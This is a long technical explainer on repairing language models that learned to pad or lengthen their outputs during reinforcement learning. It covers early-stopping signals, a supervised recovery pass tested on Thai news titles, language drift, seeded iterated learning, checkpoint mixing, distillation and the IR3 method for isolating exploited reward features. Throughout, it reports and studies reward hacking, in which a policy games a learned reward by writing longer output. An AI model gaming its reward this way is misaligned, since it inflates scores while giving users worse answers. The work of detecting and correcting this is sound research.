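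The rule also works on the less tidy scores from the two medical runs, which the researchers tested on HealthBench every 50 steps. With the weak judge, the score peaked at 0.2925 at step 200, then fell to 0.2907 at step 250 and 0.2820 at step 300. The rule would have stopped the run there and returned to the step 200 checkpoint. With the strong judge, the score dipped once, at step 400, and then recovered, so the rule would have let the run finish.

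That second decision shows how much the rule depends on the score it uses. HealthBench also grades by written criteria, most of which reward content. While the score improved, the strong-judge policy's average answer on HealthBench prompts grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, and its conciseness, rated without the criteria, fell from 5.42 to 4.04. The rule might have stopped the run if its score had come from a judge that did not use the criteria.

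The same limitation applies to another signal from that study, the self-internalization gap, which requires no outside judge. At each checkpoint, the policy writes answers with the criteria in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less probable those answers become when the criteria are removed. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to write similar answers without seeing the criteria. In all four runs, the checkpoint with the smallest gap was within 100 steps of the one the judging panel scored highest. However, the panel also used the criteria, so the gap can reveal a training judge's mistakes but not padding that the criteria themselves reward.

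*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a detector of outlying responses to decide when to stop training early. On Llama2-7B, GPT-4 rated the resulting policies better than those trained to the end against the same reward model, with or without a KL penalty. The detector may miss ordinary wordiness, because it only catches exploitation that makes responses unusual.

A developer can combine these rules by pausing the run when a length or cut-off alarm goes off and ending it after two declines in an independent score. During a pause, someone should read a sample of outputs and look at each component of the reward separately, as Verma advises when reward and evaluation diverge. If the longer outputs contain useful detail, the developer can set a new length threshold, write it down, and then resume training.

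## Recovering fluency with a short supervised pass

A policy that has learned to pad its outputs may also have learned something worth keeping. A short recovery pass trains the policy further on clean examples of the output the developer wants. The Thai title experiment is the only full test of this repair on such a policy, so the claim that it works rests on that study alone. Evidence from other kinds of training helps explain the result and choose the settings.

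### The procedure

Su and colleagues started with SmolLM3-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model with weak Thai. They translated 15,000 Chinese news titles into Thai, kept 10,000 pairs for training and held back 5,000 for evaluation. They also sampled 100,000 Chinese texts with no Thai counterpart. Training had three stages:

1. **Train.** SFT on the 10,000 pairs for three epochs, or full passes through the data. The result is the first-stage model.
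2. **Reinforce.** GRPO on the 100,000 Chinese texts for two epochs, using the reranker reward with its penalties for length and repetition.
3. **Recover.** SFT on the same 10,000 pairs for one epoch.

The third stage minimizes

recovery loss = −average of log policy(y | x) over all pairs (x, y)

where x is the Chinese source and y is the Thai title. The first stage uses the same loss, so the two differ only in starting point and number of epochs. The recovery loss has no reward term and no KL penalty.

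At each position in a reference title, including the end, SFT raises the raw score of the reference token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the policy already gives that token. Suppose a reference title ends after 40 tokens, and the padded policy gives the ending token a probability of 0.02 at that point. The increase is then proportional to 0.98. If the policy gives a place name in the same title a probability of 0.95, the increase for that token is proportional to only 0.05. The pass therefore changes the policy most where it gives the reference tokens low probability, and a padded policy should give the ending token a very low probability where the reference titles end.

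SFT treats the reference's wording as the only right answer, so it also pushes the policy hard away from good synonyms it had favored. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) draws a related conclusion, that SFT makes more redundant updates than reinforcement learning on hard reasoning problems, where the policy assigns the reference answer a very low probability.

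### Reinforcement learning as a middle stage

Su and colleagues call the second stage "semantic mid-training" because they never intended to use the model it produces. They reason that the few Thai titles show what a finished title looks like, but that the policy can learn from the plentiful Chinese texts only through the reranker, which scores meaning and favors longer outputs.

Reinforcement learning did poorly when it had to handle both meaning and form, since the run with a tight length limit produced short titles that had lost much of their meaning. If a later supervised pass will restore the form, the reinforcement stage can run with looser limits, and the developer can judge it by what remains after that pass. The supervised pass also takes much less compute, because it goes through 10,000 examples once, whereas the reinforcement stage went through 100,000 texts twice and generated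 and scored several titles for each.

### What the repaired model could do

The language model deepseek-v4-flash compared the final model's titles with the first-stage model's on the 5,000 held-out examples, using instructions that covered meaning, faithfulness to the source, fluency and title style. It rated the final model's title better on 3,613 examples (72.3%) and the first-stage model's better on 1,378 (27.6%), with 9 ties. The final model had trained on the pairs for four epochs rather than three, and no control run isolates the effect of the extra epoch.

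The judge also ranked both models' titles together with the reference title.

| | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference title | 3,723 | 865 | 412 |
| Final model | 995 | 2,602 | 1,403 |
| First-stage model | 282 | 1,533 | 3,185 |

These totals don't give the full ranking for each example, but they imply that the final model beat the first-stage model on 66% to 72% of examples, which roughly agrees with the direct comparison. It beat the reference on 20% to 26%. The repaired titles were clearly better than the first-stage titles but still much worse than the references.

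The title results can't separate gains in meaning from gains in fluency, because the judge made one overall choice. In a second test that can separate them, Su and colleagues had the models translate 100 Chinese passages, each more than 500 characters long, into Thai. They prepared the passages with help from GPT-5.5 and checked them manually. A language-model judge gave every score except BLEU, which measures word overlap.

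| | Base model | First-stage model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Entities | 2.60 | 2.70 | 3.42 |
| Events | 2.80 | 2.70 | 3.54 |
| Factual consistency | 2.72 | 2.68 | 3.52 |
| Completeness | 2.68 | 2.18 | 3.26 |
| Thai fluency | 2.42 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

The final model scored 0.72 to 1.08 points higher than the first-stage model on the four measures of meaning, but only 0.04 higher on fluency, a negligible difference with 100 passages. A successful repair should produce this pattern. The final pass used the same pairs as the first stage, so it could be expected to restore fluency only to about the first-stage model's level.

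The completeness row is the most informative. Training on short titles made the first-stage model's long translations less complete than the base model's. The final model also finished its training on short titles, but its translations were the most complete of the three, so it kept at least some of what it had learned about covering the source during reinforcement learning. Some of that advantage could come from a remaining tendency to write at length, which would help a long translation but harm a title.

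The gain did not appear on short titles, where all three models had similar BLEU scores. Su and colleagues point out that short titles contain fewer names and events, which gives the models fewer chances to differ.

### Why a small dataset may be enough

Su and colleagues did not vary the number of recovery pairs or test why 10,000 were enough. One hypothesis is that good titles across the dataset share a length, format and register, so every example provides evidence about these features even though the facts differ from one title to the next.

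Suppose the lengths of the reference titles have a standard deviation of 50 characters. A sample of 100 titles then gives the average length to within about 5 characters, and 10,000 titles give it to within half a character. But if one title is about a minister's visit to a city, the other 9,999 probably contain no evidence about that visit.

When training adds up the updates from n examples, the part they share grows in proportion to n. If the parts specific to each example point in unrelated directions, their sum grows only with the square root of n. In a batch of 32 examples, the shared part is 32 times as large as in one example, while the specific part is about 5.7 times as large. A short pass could therefore move the policy a long way toward title form while changing its handling of particular facts much less. Real updates don't separate this cleanly, because a network uses many of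 the same weights for form and content.

If the hypothesis is right, training will also quickly pick up anything else the examples have in common, including any faults.

### Evidence for and against the hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) popularized the idea that a few examples can teach form. Zhou and colleagues trained a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 examples with varied prompts and responses in a uniform style. Human raters found its answers at least as good as GPT-4's on 43% of test prompts. Adding 30 sample conversations greatly improved its dialogue. They proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use.

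Later tests of the superficial alignment hypothesis support its claim about form but contradict its claim about abilities. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained models on increasing numbers of examples and sorted the models' mistakes by type. Improvements in format leveled off after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew, up to 7,500 examples for math. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) similarly found that superficial changes were enough to make a base model's output safe and non-toxic, but the model still did worse than the fully trained one on math and factual questions.

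Raghavendra and colleagues also trained one model on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 math problems. On a math test, the LIMA model got 14.7% right and the math model 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the LIMA model's on 84.4% of the problems and the math model's on 0.24%. A language-model judge can evidently prefer polished answers even when they are wrong far more often. The Thai results also depend on a language-model judge, although its instructions included meaning and faithfulness as criteria.

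Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) used the smallest training set, in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*. Before reinforcement learning on math problems, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model on eight three-line examples with the right layout but false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 69.3% of test problems in at least one of two attempts, compared with 60.7% when the first stage used full, correct solutions and 35.0% with no SFT. Eight examples were enough to teach a layout, but eight with correct sums led to only 60.9%, so results from such tiny sets probably vary a good deal by chance.

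The same experiments show that models also learn content from SFT, including errors. Before any reinforcement learning, models trained on correct solutions solved 43.6% of the problems, while models trained entirely on corrupted ones averaged 13.8%. Even with at most 256 short layout examples, using false sums instead of true ones lowered accuracy by up to 16.5 points. Reinforcement learning then restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. In a recovery pass, SFT comes last, so any errors learned from it will remain.

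In *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that SFT after reinforcement learning hurt performance. They trained Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO to judge whether English sentences were grammatical, then gave it two epochs of SFT on the same task. The reward dropped sharply as soon as SFT began. Accuracy ended at about 67%, below the roughly 69% the model scored before any training, even with the scoring adjusted to ignore differences in format.

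They also prove that SFT must lower the reward, assuming that reinforcement learning has reached a peak from which nearby policies score worse, but they do not show how large the loss will be. Another of their inequalities limits the loss when the update is small. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, and B is the average KL divergence of the new policy from the old one, the average reward can change by at most √(B/2). For example, if B is 0.02, the limit is 0.1.

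That guarantee is of little use for repairing a badly padded policy, because the repair has to change the policy a lot. If the recovered policy always writes a kind of title that the padded policy wrote 1% of the time, B is at least log 100, or about 4.6. The limit is then above 1, so it doesn't rule anything out.

The difference in what the rewards measured helps reconcile the two studies. Niu and colleagues rewarded correct answers, so a lower reward meant a worse model. The Thai reranker rewarded coverage but also favored padding, so its score could fall even when the supervised pass restored fluency. Niu and colleagues' result is still a strong reason not to assume that a short pass is harmless. Although their model was much smaller and their task was narrow, two epochs on suitable data undid the benefit of reinforcement learning.

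### When the clean examples are translations

Some faults run through a whole dataset. Translated text, for example, often follows the phrasing of the source language in ways a native writer would avoid, a tendency known as translationese. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) cites "get well soon", which sounds like a command when translated word for word into Swedish.

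Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, measured what such data does to a fluent model. They started with a model already trained on large amounts of Norwegian text and gave it a brief round of SFT on English examples so that it would answer prompts. They then trained one version with SFT on translated Norwegian answers and another with on-policy reinforcement learning, in which the model trains only on answers it generated itself, scored for quality by another language model.

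Five native speakers then compared answers to 100 prompts for fluency alone. The reinforcement-learning version, which was trained on its own answers, won 67.5% of the comparisons with the SFT version, counting ties as half a win. The speakers judged the two equally fluent in about a third of cases, and most of the difference came from occasional translationese in the SFT answers. On an automatic fluency score, the reinforcement-learning version reached 92.2% and the SFT version 85.7%. The scoring model was trained partly to recognize machine-translated text, so it might penalize SFT, but it matched the native speakers' clear preferences 85.5% of the time.

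Fluency stayed near 93% after the first 50 steps of a longer reinforcement-learning run, but it declined from its starting point during SFT on translations. Better translations reduced the decline but did not prevent it. Fluency ranged from 68.2% with the smallest translation model to 85.7% with the largest.

A small amount of translated text was enough to reduce fluency. Samuel and colleagues replaced the 1,000 English examples in the initial SFT with Norwegian translations. One epoch was only 31 updates, and a full reinforcement-learning run followed. Final fluency was 91.0%, compared with 94.2% with the English originals.

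Swedish models show the same weakness. Kunz (2026), in *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly*, tested whether models gave natural Swedish a higher probability than translationese. An 8-billion-parameter model chose the natural version 82.1% of the time before training on translated instructions and 59.7% afterwards. Its score on a grammar test fell only from 98.6% to 98.2%, so a grammar check would have missed most of the damage. For two smaller models, Kunz had asked the translation model for natural, idiomatic Swedish, and a manual check of 20 conversations found little obvious translationese. Both models still fell to 50%, which is chance level. Kunz notes that the formal style of instruction data may also have contributed.

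The Thai recovery pairs were also translations, made from Chinese titles. The pass should therefore restore the fluency of translated titles, which may be less fluent than titles originally written in Thai. No Thai speakers rated the output, and the judge used the translated titles as its references, so the reported scores might not show the difference.

Translated data was probably still a net benefit in the Thai study. SmolLM3-3B wrote poor Thai, and the translated titles raised its fluency on long passages from 2.42 to 3.24, whereas the Norwegian model was already fluent before SFT, so SFT could have reduced its fluency. Reinforcement learning preserved fluency in the Norwegian study, but it does not always do so. Samuel and colleagues started with a policy that already wrote fluent Norwegian, and their judge scored overall quality, including conciseness. The Thai policy also trained on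 its own outputs, but its reranker scored only relevance, and its writing got worse.

### Choosing the examples

Native text is the best choice for the output side of each pair. When a Chinese-to-Thai task has no native pairs, the developer could collect native Thai titles and translate them into Chinese as inputs. The recovery loss trains the policy to produce only the Thai, so the policy would not learn to imitate faults in the Chinese. Nobody has tested this for a recovery pass, and the policy would need to handle slightly odd inputs.

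The quality and variety of the training examples matter more than their number. Zhou and colleagues trained one copy of a smaller model on 2,000 forum answers filtered for quality and style, and another on 2,000 unfiltered answers. The first copy scored about half a point higher on a scale from 1 to 6. Training on varied questions also gave better results than training on the same number of uniform how-to articles, although the two sources differed in other ways. Adding more examples of the same kind made little difference.

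The developer should check the reference titles as a set as well as one by one, because titles that are acceptable individually can still be too long or too uniform as a group. This means looking at the set's length distribution, most common opening words and share of stock phrases, since the policy is likely to learn all three. The developer should also check each title's facts against its source. If many titles contain details that are missing from their sources, the pass will teach the policy to invent details.

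A policy trained only on the shortest titles may stop padding sooner, but it will probably write titles that are too short for complicated stories. Keeping the natural spread of lengths avoids this. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) compared short examples with examples of varied length for SFT before reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The short examples sometimes gave better results straight after SFT but often led to worse results after reinforcement learning. A recovery pass has no later stage, so that drawback may not apply.

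The tests on format suggest starting with a few hundred examples and adding more only if the output is still wrong. A policy that reinforcement learning has pushed toward padding may need more, since those tests didn't include one. A developer with 10,000 pairs can run the pass on 100, 1,000 and all 10,000 from the same checkpoint and compare the results.

Reusing the pairs from the first stage, as Su and colleagues did, requires no new data and returns the policy to titles it has already learned. But a fourth epoch on the same titles makes the policy more likely to memorize them. If the developer has enough data, reserving some pairs for the recovery is safer.

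### Learning rate and duration

The learning rate sets the size of each update. Su and colleagues do not report the rate they used for recovery, so the nearest guidance comes from other SFT runs.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) tried two learning rates when training a model on examples of corrected statements. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, the model was often unstable and sometimes wrote gibberish. At 6 × 10⁻⁶, it had neither problem. Samuel and colleagues used 2 × 10⁻⁶ for their 11-billion-parameter model, and Zhou and colleagues began at 10⁻⁵ and reduced the rate to 10⁻⁶ during training. Misra and colleagues used 2 × 10⁻⁵, but on a much smaller model. The right learning rate also depends on the batch size and the optimizer. For a model with several billion parameters, it would be reasonable to try 10⁻⁶, 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, starting each run from the same checkpoint.

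The amount of training in a supervised pass depends on the size of the dataset as well as the number of epochs. With batches of 32, one epoch is about 313 updates on 10,000 pairs, but only about 31 on 1,000. In the Norwegian study, 31 updates of SFT on English examples were enough to make the model sometimes answer Norwegian prompts in English, and reinforcement learning was needed to correct this.

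*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* found that two epochs on half the examples usually worked better than one epoch on all of them. That result also comes from SFT before reinforcement learning, where the aim is to learn a task. Repetition may be riskier in a recovery pass because the policy could lose abilities it already has. When Samuel and colleagues extended their English SFT from one epoch to four, fluency after reinforcement learning fell from 94.2% to 92.8%, a small drop that could partly be chance.

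*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) reports that if supervised fine-tuning goes on too long, later reinforcement learning can't restore the ability the model has lost on unfamiliar problems. A developer should therefore save the checkpoint from before the recovery pass, so they can restart from it with a shorter pass.

The loss on held-out examples is a poor guide to when to stop. Zhou and colleagues trained for 15 epochs and found that perplexity, a measure based on that loss, did not track the quality of the model's answers. They instead read answers to 50 prompts and chose a checkpoint between the fifth and tenth epochs. For a recovery pass of about 300 updates, the developer could save a checkpoint every 25 or 50 updates and generate outputs for the same prompts each time.

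### Signs of a pass that is too short or too long

Su and colleagues report only one duration, so the signs in this table are predictions from the way SFT works.

| What to examine | Pass too short | Pass too long |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Some outputs still run to several times the reference length | Outputs stay short even when the source needs more |
| Format | A title continues into a summary or a list | Nearly every output follows the same template |
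| Content | Good coverage, with repeated or minor details | Missing names and events |
| Wording | Filler left over from reinforcement learning | Stock phrases or translationese from the recovery data |

The repair may reach some prompts before others, so an average can hide titles that are still too long. If 80% of titles are back to 160 characters and 20% still run to 530, the median is 160, which looks like a complete repair even though one title in five is unusable. The mean is 234, and the 90th percentile is 530, which shows the problem clearly.

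A pass that runs too long should make the policy increasingly like the first-stage model, because both learn from the same pairs. Comparing the two at every checkpoint is therefore useful. If the policy's lead over the first-stage model in meaning shrinks while its length and fluency no longer improve, the pass has gone on too long, and the developer should go back to the last checkpoint before the lead began to shrink.

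Sometimes the lead shrinks before the length is right, so no checkpoint is good on both measures. A lower learning rate or recovery examples that cover their sources more fully may help. If neither does, the developer can try a method that restores form without a separate pass, or return to an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint with less padding to remove.

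## Other ways to restore fluent output

A recovery pass needs clean examples and repairs a policy only after its writing has deteriorated. Other methods keep the policy fluent during reinforcement learning, or repair it afterwards with an earlier checkpoint, a small extra round of reinforcement learning, or a better reward. They differ in what they require and in how much of the benefit of training they undo.

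### Language drift

Some of these methods come from research on language drift, in which models that learned to write from human text lose that ability while training on a task. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes three forms. A model may drop grammar that the task doesn't need, so that "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?". It may change what words mean, as when "an old teaching" came to stand for "an old man". Or its actions may stop matching its words, as when an agent agrees to one trade and makes another.

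One study of drift uses a translation game. One small network translates French captions into English, and a second translates the English into German. Each network first trains separately on human translations. The two then train together with a reward based only on the quality of the German, so nothing rewards them for keeping the English correct.

Joint training raised the German BLEU score by 11.3 points, from 15.7 to 27.0, but lowered the English score by 10.2 points, from 29.4 to 19.2. The English output contained repeated phrases and invented words such as "cfighting". Freezing the first network preserved its English but limited the gain in German to 5.3 points. Drifting messages often become long, so another run capped each English message at the length of the French caption. The English score still fell by 6.0 points, so the cap prevented less than half of the damage.

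### Training on both losses at once

Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, use the term supervised self-play (S2P) for methods that combine task training with imitation of human examples. In the translation game, S2P adds the two losses at every step:

loss = task loss + α × supervised loss

With α at 0.1, the German score rose by 11.8 points, but the English still drifted. Setting α to 1 or 5 stopped the drift, but the German score ended 0.9 or 3.6 points, respectively, below that of the best method in the study.

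In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found that S2P's protection did not last, and the English score collapsed suddenly after about 150,000 steps. A larger α only delayed the collapse and lowered the German score. Early in training, the updates from the two losses were unrelated on average, but they began to point in opposite directions when the English collapsed. The researchers suspect the cause was a mismatch between the supervised examples, which came from a general translation dataset, and the captions used for the task. The timing supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

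Developers can add a supervised loss to reinforcement learning in the same way, as the TikTok engineers did for their query rewriter. A simple calculation shows how α affects length. Suppose a title should end at a certain point, but continuing would raise the expected reward by d. If p is the probability of stopping there, reinforcement learning pushes the ending token's raw score down in proportion to d × p × (1 − p). The supervised loss pushes it up in proportion to α × (1 − p). If both losses apply to the same title, they balance at

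p = α / d

With d at 0.5 and α at 0.1, the policy's probability p of stopping at the right point is only 20%. Once α reaches 0.5, the supervised loss dominates and p approaches 1. A mixed loss can therefore leave some padding, whereas a recovery pass has no reward term to discourage stopping.

The order of training also matters. In a toy game, Lowe and colleagues had networks develop words for ten objects, then trained them on the correct words for four. The networks learned those four but kept their own words for the rest, so different words could end up with the same meaning. When networks learned the four correct words first, they filled in the others sensibly.

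This result is less worrying for a recovery pass because a language model already knows the language before reinforcement learning begins. A harder game, in which one network described a photo in English and another had to pick it out of ten, gave more encouraging results. Alternating between supervised and task training worked much better than one supervised stage followed by one task stage. Each round of task training usually lowered performance with human English, but the next supervised round more than made up for it. Several short recovery rounds during reinforcement learning might therefore work better than a single one at the end.

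### Alternating task training with imitation

The best method in the translation study was seeded iterated learning (SIL). It repeats three steps:

1. Copy the current model, called the student, to make a teacher, and train the teacher on the task.
2. Generate outputs from the teacher for the training inputs, always choosing the most probable token.
3. Train the student to imitate those outputs for a limited number of steps.

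The student never trains on the task reward. SIL raised the German score by 12.6 points, kept the English score at its starting level, and used no human examples after the initial training.

The idea behind SIL is that when a student imitates its teacher for a short time, it picks up regular patterns more easily than isolated oddities. In most rounds, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's, which fits this explanation. But SIL has to continue as long as task training does. When Lu and colleagues stopped it partway through and continued ordinary task training, the English score began to fall sharply.

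SIL's models fitted human text less well than S2P's, giving human translations a lower probability. The combined method, supervised seeded iterated learning (SSIL), adds the supervised loss to the teacher's training and leaves the student's unchanged. It avoided the late collapse, matched the other two methods on German and had the highest English score. It fitted human text better than SIL, though not as well as S2P. Mixing human examples into the student's data instead was unstable and needed careful tuning.

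These were small networks on a narrow task, and padding may be harder for SIL to remove than broken grammar. If the teacher pads almost every output, the student will probably learn to pad as well, because padding is then a regular pattern. A developer could filter out long outputs before the imitation step if the teacher still writes enough short ones.

### Moving back toward an earlier model

A developer with no clean examples may still have a checkpoint from before the padding began. One option is to mix the raw token scores of that checkpoint with those of the current policy:

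mixed score = (1 − w) × earlier score + w × current score

Recall that the best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to reference × exp(r/β). If the earlier checkpoint is the reference and we mix the probabilities of whole outputs, the result is proportional to

reference × exp(w × r/β)

This is the best policy for a KL coefficient of β/w, so setting w to one half has the same effect as doubling β. In the earlier example with a small bonus per token, doubling β halved both the padding and the gain in quality. Mixing token by token only approximates that policy, but it requires no retraining.

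Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) found in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* that training toward a mixture of this kind cut a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's token use by 54.63% without lowering its performance. In their experiment, however, the earlier model was the wordy one, so the result shows that mixing can control length but not that it can repair a policy that learned to pad.

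Elastic Reset, a method from 2023, resets the policy's weights instead. During training, it keeps a running average of those weights. At intervals, it replaces the policy with that average and resets the average to the initial model. If each update keeps 99% of the old average, the initial model still accounts for about 37% of it after 100 updates. In tests that included a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, the policy recovered quickly after each reset and earned more reward with less drift in the same number of steps.

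Quick recovery is useful only if the reward is sound. If the reward favors long titles, the policy would probably return to padding just as quickly. Mixing weights and resetting them both act on padding and real improvement without distinguishing between them, so either method can remove some of each.

### Resetting the reference model

A reference reset replaces the reference model in the KL penalty with a copy of the current policy, so the policy can move further from where it started. In theory, the best policy after i such rounds is the same as with a KL coefficient of β/i, so three rounds would triple the padding in the earlier example.

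Real training can give different results. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) trained models to summarize Reddit posts and reset the reference model at fixed intervals. The table gives the percentage of summaries that a gold reward model scored above the reference summary.

| Starting model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
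|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

In a test on Pythia 1B, lowering β did not produce the same gains. The proposed explanation is that if training continues after the reward levels off, the policy settles where small changes to its weights barely affect the reward. In one run with Pythia 1B, the reward model also predicted the gold model's preferences better at those points.

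Results on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, were mixed. With the smallest of three models, reference resets had a win rate of 17.4%, compared with 16.9% for a fixed KL penalty, as scored by a language-model judge. Resets did worse than the penalty with the two larger models, at 27.1% compared with 27.6% and 49.2% compared with 52.8%.

Gradient regularization, which directly penalizes the size of the gradient, did better than either method with all three models, reaching 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2%. It steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change can alter the score a lot. Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could still lead to a flat region where the reward is wrong. Padding may be such a region, because each extra token often adds only a little to the score.

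The win rates were not adjusted for length, and the gold model in the Reddit experiment is from the Skywork family, whose models slightly favored longer chat responses in the tests described earlier. These results therefore can't show whether either method reduces padding. Both methods also act during training. If the policy already pads its responses, resetting the reference to that policy would make the padding part of the new baseline.

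### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation trains a student on outputs that it writes itself, while a teacher supplies a probability for every token. To restore fluency, the developer can use the padded policy as the student and an earlier fluent checkpoint as the teacher. A common version gives each token the score

log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

Suppose the student has finished a good title but is likely to continue. The teacher gives the ending token a probability of 0.6, and the student gives it 0.02, so ending there scores log(0.6/0.02), or about 3.4. All other tokens together have a probability of 0.4 under the teacher and 0.98 under the student, so continuing scores about −0.9 on average. The student therefore learns to end the title at that point.

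SFT on clean titles trains the policy only on text that ends on time, whereas distillation can also teach it to stop once it has written too much. But the teacher may give a poor training signal in those cases, because after several padded sentences even a fluent model may assign high probability to another.

*Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs* (2026) applies a related idea to models damaged by compression or further training. It trains the damaged model to match a reference model that kept the lost ability, by minimizing KL(reference, student). This loss penalizes the student most for giving low probability to text that the reference model would write. The token score above corresponds to KL(student, reference), which targets padding more directly because it penalizes the student for writing text that is unlikely under the reference model.

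The clearest example of restored behavior comes from Thinking Machines, an AI company. Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports that fine-tuning a model on a company's internal data often weakens its ability to follow instructions, and that on-policy distillation restored this ability. This is only indirect evidence that distillation can fix padding, because the model lost instruction following rather than fluency, and the damage came from fine-tuning rather than a learned reward.

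If the developer has good examples, SFT may work as well as on-policy distillation. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) compared these and two other methods for transferring skills from several teachers to one model. In one setting with Qwen3-8B, all four methods recovered between 96.9% and 98.2% of the teachers' gains. Across four models, on-policy distillation had no consistent advantage on the trained tasks. It preserved other abilities better than SFT by an average of 1.1 benchmark points, but not in every case.

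On-policy distillation is more attractive when clean examples are missing. *Recovering General Capabilities via Uncertainty-Calibrated Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses teachers to restore general abilities when the original training data are unavailable. It also filters the updates by how strongly the teacher supports each token the student wrote.

The main danger is losing what the policy learned after the fluent checkpoint. Distillation penalizes every difference from that checkpoint, including better coverage of the source, and a long enough run would turn the policy back into it. The developer should stop distilling as soon as length and fluency recover.

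### A second reinforcement stage for brevity

Fatemi and colleagues shortened the output of reasoning models with a second stage of reinforcement learning, using PPO on only eight math problems. They chose problems that the model could sometimes solve. The reward was +1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for an answer without the required box, with no term for length.

Answers became shorter because of how PPO distributes credit. Let R be the amount by which the final reward exceeds the critic's prediction, T the number of tokens, and λ a smoothing setting below 1. The average credit per token is then roughly

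R / (T × (1 − λ))

With λ at 0.95 and R at 1, each token receives about 0.02 in a correct answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.005 in one of 4,000. Like GRPO's division by length, this favors short answers when they are correct but long answers when they are wrong, so the method needs problems that the model gets right reasonably often.

The table shows accuracy, with average tokens in parentheses. MMLU-STEM consists of multiple-choice science questions, and the other three tests cover math.

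| Test | 1.5B model, before | 1.5B model, after | 7B model, before | 7B model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.2% (4,842) | 81.0% (1,965) | 92.9% (3,718) | 90.3% (2,041) |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% (12,104) | 30.0% (6,752) | 53.3% (10,510) | 51.7% (6,632) |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% (7,847) | 69.4% (2,936) | 89.4% (5,674) | 88.1% (3,220) |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% (2,597) | 53.1% (821) | 50.7% (1,093) | 58.1% (701) |

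Average answer length fell by 54% for the smaller model and 40% for the larger one. Average accuracy rose because of large gains on MMLU-STEM, but every math score fell by 1 to 3 points, so Fatemi and colleagues' report that accuracy held up is true only of the average. They chose checkpoints that gave short answers with reasonable accuracy, and other checkpoints balanced length and accuracy differently.

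This approach suits tasks with an answer checker. If a learned reward scores padded text higher, shorter outputs won't get the positive advantages they need. The developer would first have to find a reward that doesn't favor length.

### Separating the exploited part of the reward

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, try to construct such a reward from the behavior of the trained policy. Their method needs outputs from the policy before and after reinforcement learning, but not the original reward model. It has four stages:

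1. **Reconstruct the reward.** A new reward model sees five responses to a prompt, one from the trained policy and four from the earlier model. It learns to give the trained policy's response the highest score, using a version of the Bradley-Terry formula for more than two options.
2. **Split it into features.** A sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a combination of a few features, breaks the score into a sum of separate contributions.
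3. **Find the exploited features.** The method compares each feature's contribution on known bad outputs with its usual contribution. It flags features that raise the reward and lie more than two standard deviations above normal.
4. **Retrain the policy.** The developer removes or penalizes the flagged part of the reward, with a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to its current state.

For a policy with length bias, the third stage flagged 22 features: eight for verbose elaboration, six for restatement, five for unnecessary caveats and three for padding in lists. Their combined score ranked a random bad response above a random good one 88% of the time, compared with 79% for a simple rule based on length. The features therefore add some information beyond length, although length alone already separates bad responses from good ones fairly well.

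Beigi and colleagues tested four ways to retrain the policy. The table shows how often the policy's responses were both longer and worse than the alternatives, and its win rate against responses of the same length.

| Method | Longer and worse | Win rate at equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 42% | 50.0% |
| Length penalty | 32% | 56.2% |
| Remove the exploited part | 21% | 63.5% |
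| Penalize the exploited part | 16% | 67.2% |
| Cap the exploited part | 15% | 68.5% |
| SFT on filtered outputs | 24% | 71.8% |

The last method samples several responses from the current policy, selects the best under the repaired reward, discards it if the exploited features still contribute too much, and uses the remaining selections for SFT. The paper ranks this method last of its four, which contradicts the 71.8% in its results table, so that number may be an error. The method is still appealing because it generates its own training examples and uses about half as much compute as the others.

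Sampling several outputs per prompt and keeping the clean ones works only if the policy still writes some clean outputs. If 5% of outputs are clean, 16 samples will include at least one clean output for about 56% of prompts. At 1%, this falls to about 15%.

IR3 also needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of bad outputs, so the developer must already know what the fault looks like. Features for "verbose elaboration" may include useful detail, and removing them could shift the policy toward another bias. The checks described earlier for corrected reward models also apply here.

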